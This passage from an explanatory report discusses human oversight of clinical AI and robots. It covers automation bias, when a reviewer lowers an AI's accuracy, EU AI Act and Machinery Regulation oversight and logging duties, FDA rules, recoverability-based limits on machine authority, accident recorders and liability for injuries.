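The evidence for limiting workload is mixed. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that a high workload, complex tasks and short deadlines make automation bias more likely. But in an experiment with pathology images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. There were few such cases, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.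 A limit is sensible, but neither paper shows how many cases an hour are too many. A hospital could find out by planting similar errors at different workloads and checking where the catch rate starts to fall.

Practice without AI is only a recommendation so far. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it, which would at least show whether skills were declining. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

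### Keeping a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI

If an AI system becomes more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer may start to make the results worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its correct answers. The share of correct answers after review is:

*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Review improves accuracy only if *w*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong, is less than *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, *w* must be below about 5.6 percent. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time and the reviewer still corrects half of its errors, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent.

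The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to apply this to their 736 decisions:

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge choosing between the two answers | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. But they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck with their own mistake. Accepting every CORA answer would have been more accurate than letting the physicians decide. CORA used a fairly modest language model in this test. With GPT-5, it answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly, so reviewers would have to make even fewer mistakes to improve on its accuracy.

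Trials of diagnosis have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians did better with the AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Supporters of removing the human reviewer can reasonably argue that a check that lowers accuracy puts patients at risk.

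One reason to keep the reviewer is that the physicians knew the answer to 48 questions that CORA got wrong (last row of the table), so a better way of combining the two could outperform either alone. The tests also favour the AI because somebody has already gathered and written down the relevant facts. A physician on a ward can examine the patient, notice that they look much sicker than their record suggests, or phone a relative. If the AI lacks those facts, its score on written cases is a poor guide to whether it could manage without the physician.

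Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 10 of them would be fatal. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, including 5 of the fatal ones, but orders an unnecessary blood test in 99 of the other cases. Average accuracy falls because there are now 149 errors instead of 100, but most patients would still want the reviewer to stay. That would change if the reviewer's own mistakes were also dangerous, such as withholding a drug that the patient needed.

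The evidence for removing reviewers is therefore strongest for written questions where the AI and the physician have the same information. It is much weaker for decisions that depend on seeing the patient, and the trials rarely measure how severe each side's errors are. Before removing a reviewer, a hospital should compare the AI's performance with and without review on the hospital's own patients, and count serious errors separately.

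It could also change what the reviewer is allowed to do. For example, a reviewer might be allowed to put a recommendation on hold and ask for a test, but need a second opinion to replace it. That reviewer could still stop a dangerous prescription. If the reviewer is wrong, the result is usually a delay, which is acceptable for a routine dose increase but not for a patient who needs treatment within minutes.

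## What the law requires before a machine may act on patients

In the European Union (EU) and the United States, manufacturers must meet legal conditions before they may sell many machines that act on patients. Some of these conditions concern supervision, so a hospital can't always decide for itself who supervises a machine. Which conditions apply depends largely on the machine's intended purpose, meaning the use its manufacturer declares. A robot arm sold for moving boxes can fall under a different law from the same arm sold for holding a patient's leg during surgery.

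### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act is in force, according to the official law database EUR-Lex, but its main duties for "high-risk" AI systems don't apply yet. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess that device before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI.

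Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
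- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities fit some machines better than others. A physician can reverse an AI system's prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but nobody can reverse a cut made by a surgical robot. Its manufacturer would also have to work out what counts as a safe halt at each step of the operation.

The hospital has duties too. Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

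The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after sale. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act doesn't specify which signals a surgical robot should record or how often, so one manufacturer might log every motor command while another logs only the start and end of each task.

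### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July 2026. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the law.

| Type of system | Example | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act itself lists | Software that ranks emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
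| AI in medical devices and certain other products | Surgical robot | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Delivery robot that uses AI to detect people | 2 August 2027 | Equivalent rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

Medical device manufacturers had asked for the AI in their products to be regulated only under device law, and the European Parliament had proposed this. According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise kept medical devices under both device law and the AI Act. To reduce duplication, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives at least equal protection. The Omnibus allows it to then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework. A company now designing a surgical robot therefore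 can't be sure which law will require it to provide oversight, though it knows roughly what that oversight will have to be.

Some robots may never have to meet the new duties. According to the law firm Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as the design doesn't materially change. For example, a company that sells its first surgical robot in June 2028 could still sell identical robots in 2030 without meeting Article 14. The exemption prevents a sudden shortage of equipment, but it also gives the company a reason to put off improvements, possibly including a better way for the surgeon to stop the robot.

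### Two robots in the same hospital

A robot that clips and cuts tissue during surgery is a medical device because it treats patients. A robot that only carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards is generally machinery rather than a medical device, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers it. This regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

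The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, which moves and works without an operator's constant involvement, to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function sends information to a person at a distance and lets them give a few orders. The supervisor can stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position. The information must give them a complete and accurate view of what the robot is doing and alert them to dangers that need their intervention. The robot must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

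This is live supervision, though the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. One person could supervise several delivery robots if each one reliably signals when it needs attention. The supervisor may restart a robot remotely only when they can see the area around it, directly or through a camera. A hospital whose robots use basement corridors would need cameras there, or someone to walk down and check.

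The Machinery Regulation also requires logs. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Records of interventions in the software and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. These records are for authorities to check whether the machine complies with the law, and the regulation doesn't give an injured patient a right to see them.

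Article 14 of the AI Act won't apply to the delivery robot directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on human oversight, logs and incident reports. EUROGIP notes that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

The list of requirements to transfer doesn't include Article 26, so the AI Act will require the hospital to assign a trained overseer to the surgical robot but not to the delivery robot. Workplace safety laws may partly fill this gap.

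| | Delivery robot | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation and AI Act |
| Human supervision | Remote supervisory function | Overseer with the abilities in Article 14 |
| AI requirements apply | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act requires the hospital to assign a trained overseer | No | Yes |

Only some of the AI in a delivery robot counts as a safety component. A vision system that detects people does, and a pre-execution gate would too, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that only picks the fastest route doesn't, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

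The two laws overlap, because a surgical robot is also a machine and must meet the machinery requirements that are more specific than those for devices. They also leave a gap, because machinery law concentrates on hazards such as collisions and trapped hands. If the delivery robot takes medicine to the wrong patient, the main protection is the hospital's own procedure for checking medicines.

### Advice and action under US law

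In the United States, the FDA's authority depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
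3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion in effect tests whether the professional can supervise the software. The risk-management company Kovrr explains that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails it, because clinicians don't have time to review the reasons. The same program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may therefore pass if it shows its inputs to a doctor calmly reviewing a chart, but probably won't if it sends an alert that demands immediate action in an emergency department.

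This exemption doesn't cover software that acts, because a program that changes a dose by itself isn't recommending anything to a professional. It also doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

A manufacturer can usually bring a device to market in one of three ways, which Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues describe for surgical technology in a draft paper, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*. The FDA clears a device through the 510(k) pathway if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, such as the first automated insulin controllers. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and is for high-risk devices. The draft notes that it is rare for surgical AI tools.

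Guzman and colleagues argue that surgery needs stricter rules than diagnosis because a surgeon has less chance to catch a wrong recommendation before it causes harm. They would put any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself in the highest of three risk tiers. That dividing line is sensible, but their examples make it less clear because they include the MIRA and Versius robots, which surgeons operate from a console and which the FDA authorised through De Novo.

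### Updating a device that learns

A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Resubmitting is slow for software that improves with new data, so the FDA lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* reports that the agency finalised its guidance on these plans in August 2025.

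According to Guzman and colleagues, a plan has three parts. It describes the changes the company wants to make, sets out how the company will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that marks the bile duct on a surgeon's screen. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new cameras, but release the new version only if it marks the duct correctly in at least 99 percent of 2,000 images it hasn't processed before. The company would need a new submission to have the software steer the cutting instrument as well, however well the software performs.

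The plan protects patients only if the test measures the right thing. In the rabbit study, the more dangerous policy could have passed a test based only on recorded operations. Guzman and colleagues also warn that software can score well on technical measures without improving surgical outcomes. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, by the robotic surgeon Prokar Dasgupta and colleagues, calls for new licensing rules and closer monitoring of robots that change after approval.

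The FDA's position on AI agents has to be inferred from individual cases. It has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah's prescription pilot, and it has cleared an insulin app in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI in device software covers risk management and monitoring throughout a product's life. But the guidance organises oversight around the product, as Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. An agent that manages a patient for months could endanger that patient through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

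### Technical standards

Laws set general goals such as "a safe state", and technical standards turn them into requirements that a laboratory can test. In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Standards are usually voluntary, but a company that does not follow them has to prove compliance in another way.

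ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and, according to Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, addresses hazards from robots that interact physically with people. The 2014 edition excludes medical devices, so it could guide the design of a robot that fetches things for a patient at home, but not a surgical robot.

IEC 80601-2-77 sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means the functions whose failure would create an unacceptable risk. IEC TR 60601-4-1, which covers medical equipment with some autonomy, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It helps manufacturers describe how much of a task their equipment does by itself and what that means for risk. Neither document specifies how many of a robot's errors a surgeon has to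 catch.

### The hospital's own decision

Permission to sell a machine doesn't oblige a hospital to use it. I. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. Hospitals have to check it themselves, and some can't afford to. Cohen adds that the same system may perform very differently in different hospitals, so one hospital can't simply rely on another's tests.

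Professional bodies have begun to offer guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published recommendations with an industry coalition. The American Medical Association followed in October 2026 with a framework for AI agents. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should establish what the AI does, what evidence shows it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework isn't binding, and its central principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", leaves open how much evidence a particular action requires.

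### Letting recoverability limit the machine's authority

Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November, proposes that a machine's authority should always depend on how well people could recover from its plausible failures, as well as on how well it performs. The two researchers, who work in medical informatics in the United States and China, call this recoverability-gated entrustment.

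They divide recoverability into four tests and illustrate the approach with a decision about repositioning a patient. Nurses turn patients who can't move by themselves to prevent pressure sores. The details in this table are hypothetical:

| Test | Question | A robot turning a patient in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Would anyone notice the failure in time? | A loose breathing tube sets off an alarm, but a sedated patient can't report a painful hip |
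| Interruptibility | Can someone stop the action safely? | The robot can pause, but a half-turned patient may roll |
| Reversibility or compensability | Can staff undo the harm or treat it? | The robot can lower the patient back, but it can't undo a fracture |
| Bounded consequences | Would the harm stay small? | A force limit reduces the risk to bones, but a fall could still kill |

If the robot fails a test, the hospital should restrict its role, have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it. The hospital might let the robot turn an alert patient who can call out, with a nurse at the bedside. If the patient is sedated and on a ventilator, it might have nurses do the turning while the robot only supports the patient's weight. A manufacturer might solve part of the problem by adding sensors that detect tension on the ventilator tube.

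Liu and Liu arrange the permitted actions on a "physical entrustment ladder". A hospital's own ladder for turning patients might start with the robot reminding a nurse that a turn is due, then progress to supporting the patient's weight, turning the patient while a nurse holds a stop control, and finally turning the patient alone. The robot would move up only if it performed well and people could recover from its failures at the next step.

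Performance alone is a weak basis for promotion. If a robot turns patients 1,000 times without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. A ward with 20 patients who each need turning every two hours has 240 turns a day, so at that rate the robot would have about five serious failures a week. Whether it should work there depends on how those failures affect the patients.

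The staff who would work with such robots may use a different criterion for which tasks to automate. In a study by Song and colleagues, intensive-care clinicians mostly supported automating routine tasks, such as measuring glucose, but not tasks that need fine clinical judgement, such as choosing ventilator settings. This distinction is based on how difficult the decision is. Turning a patient requires fairly little judgement, but a mistake can cause irreversible harm.

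Nobody has tested the proposal, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. Two hospital committees could apply the four tests to the same robot and reach different conclusions. The tests also focus on what happens if the robot fails. A hospital that refuses the robot still has to consider the harm from working without it, such as nurses who injure their backs and patients who get pressure sores because staff don't turn them on time.

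### Recoverable treatment

In their paper on software agents, Liu and Liu distinguish between reversing an action and recovering a patient's treatment. In their example, a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task may remove the only reminder, leaving nobody responsible for making sure the test takes place.

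A pre-execution gate could approve all four steps, because the danger is that something fails to happen afterwards. Liu and Liu therefore propose a supervisor outside the agent that keeps a ledger of obligations. The test would stay on the ledger, with a deadline and a named clinician, until a result for the right patient arrived and somebody reviewed it. The agent couldn't remove the entry or change the supervisor's rules.

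They also propose that the agent should lose authority automatically when time or information for correcting the treatment runs low. The supervisor would allow one of four states: full delegated action, restricted action, recommendations only, or human control. To complete a handover, a clinician would have to confirm that they understood the situation and accept responsibility, not just receive an alert. This proposal is also untested, and the thresholds for each drug would need clinical research.

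### The ethical black box

When a machine harms someone, people need to find out why. Alan Winfield, whose work on ethical robots appears earlier, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in a 2017 paper that every robot working among people should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store the robot's sensor data, internal state and decisions, with the time of each.

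Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later described an imagined accident to show what such a recorder could settle. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. Bruises on her legs suggest that the robot ran into her. Her family wants to know whether it caused the fall and why it didn't call for help, as it should have.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a patient in a dark hospital corridor. The investigators could narrow down the cause by comparing records:

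| What the records show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The scanner didn't register the patient | Sensing |
| The scanner registered the patient, but the monitor sent no stop command | Monitor or its rules |
| The monitor sent a stop command, but it didn't reach the motors | Communication |
| The motors received the command, but the wheels kept turning | Brakes or a slippery floor |
| Somebody had switched off the monitor | Staff procedures or maintenance |

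They would also need the software version, the safety rules in force, any action by the remote supervisor, and synchronized clocks. A half-second clock error could make the stop command appear to have come after the collision. The recorder should be separate from the robot's main computer, because a crash of that computer could otherwise destroy the evidence.

The logs that EU law requires may fall short of this. An AI Act log might cover only selected events, and the hospital could delete it after six months unless another law requires longer storage. For a learned controller, a recorder can show which images went in and which command came out, but not necessarily why the network produced that command. Cameras on a ward also raise a privacy problem because they record patients who have nothing to do with the accident. To limit this, the recorder could overwrite old images unless an impact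 or an emergency stop triggered it to save them.

Investigating an accident requires investigators as well as data. Aviation has independent investigators with the power to collect evidence and publish what they find, but nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. A hospital or manufacturer that examines its own robot's records may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

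### A required overseer may not be an effective one

The main criticism of these laws is that they can require an overseer without ensuring that oversight works. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do what such policies require. The policies can therefore make a faulty system seem safe and shift the blame from the people who built or chose it to the person supposed to catch its errors.

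Evidence from medicine supports his argument. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training did much worse when their AI advice contained errors than when it didn't, and a surgeon may have half a second to stop a robot. Article 14 would require a stop button for the surgeon but doesn't set a minimum share of errors the surgeon must catch. Liu and Liu similarly argue that the power to override a software agent is worthless once it is too late to correct the treatment.

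The Omnibus also weakened the duty of organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff know enough about it. They now only have to take measures to support this knowledge, and don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 is only one of its protections. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, meet accuracy and robustness requirements, and monitor their products after sale, so the overseer is meant to catch what these other protections miss. Article 14 also requires a design that people can oversee "effectively", so an assessor could reject a robot that moves too fast for its surgeon to supervise. This is a good reply if assessors ask for evidence that oversight works, but without an agreed test, a manufacturer might satisfy them with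 a training manual and a stop button.

An imperfect overseer who can put a prescription on hold is often better than none, but reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. A stronger remedy would be to make manufacturers test the person and the machine together, with planted errors and realistic time limits, and publish how many errors people caught. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices already recommends testing whether a person can do what the fallback requires of them. If people can't respond in time, the manufacturer should have to provide an automatic check or slow the machine down.

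### Who is liable for an injury

No single party is automatically liable when a supervised machine harms someone. The presence of an overseer doesn't excuse the manufacturer of a defective machine, and the overseer isn't liable for every error they fail to stop. Courts usually ask what went wrong and who should have prevented it. For an injury during robotic surgery, the answer might be:

| Cause of the injury | Who may be liable |
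|---|---|
| The robot cuts the wrong duct despite proper use | Manufacturer |
| The surgeon ignores a clear warning | Surgeon, and often the hospital as employer |
| The hospital skips a safety update or assigns an untrained overseer | Hospital |
| The design relies on the surgeon to react faster than a person can | Manufacturer, and possibly a hospital that was aware of the problem |

When several of these causes combine, the parties may share liability or blame each other. Guzman and colleagues note that liability is especially unclear when one company makes the robot and another writes its software.

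The EU has made it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. As Fair Observer notes, the EU's updated product liability rules expressly cover software and AI systems. They apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mainly on each country's own law.

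Becker's Hospital Review cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the WHO's European region, fewer than one in ten, reported standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error. Becker's also reports that the United States has no coordinated national approach, so liability can fall inconsistently on developers, clinicians and hospitals.

US patients can generally sue a clinician for malpractice or a manufacturer over a defective product. But the Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients mostly can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device with full premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, unless the manufacturer broke federal requirements. A patient injured by a surgical robot with that approval could therefore have a claim only against the surgeon or the hospital, even if neither could have stopped the robot in time.
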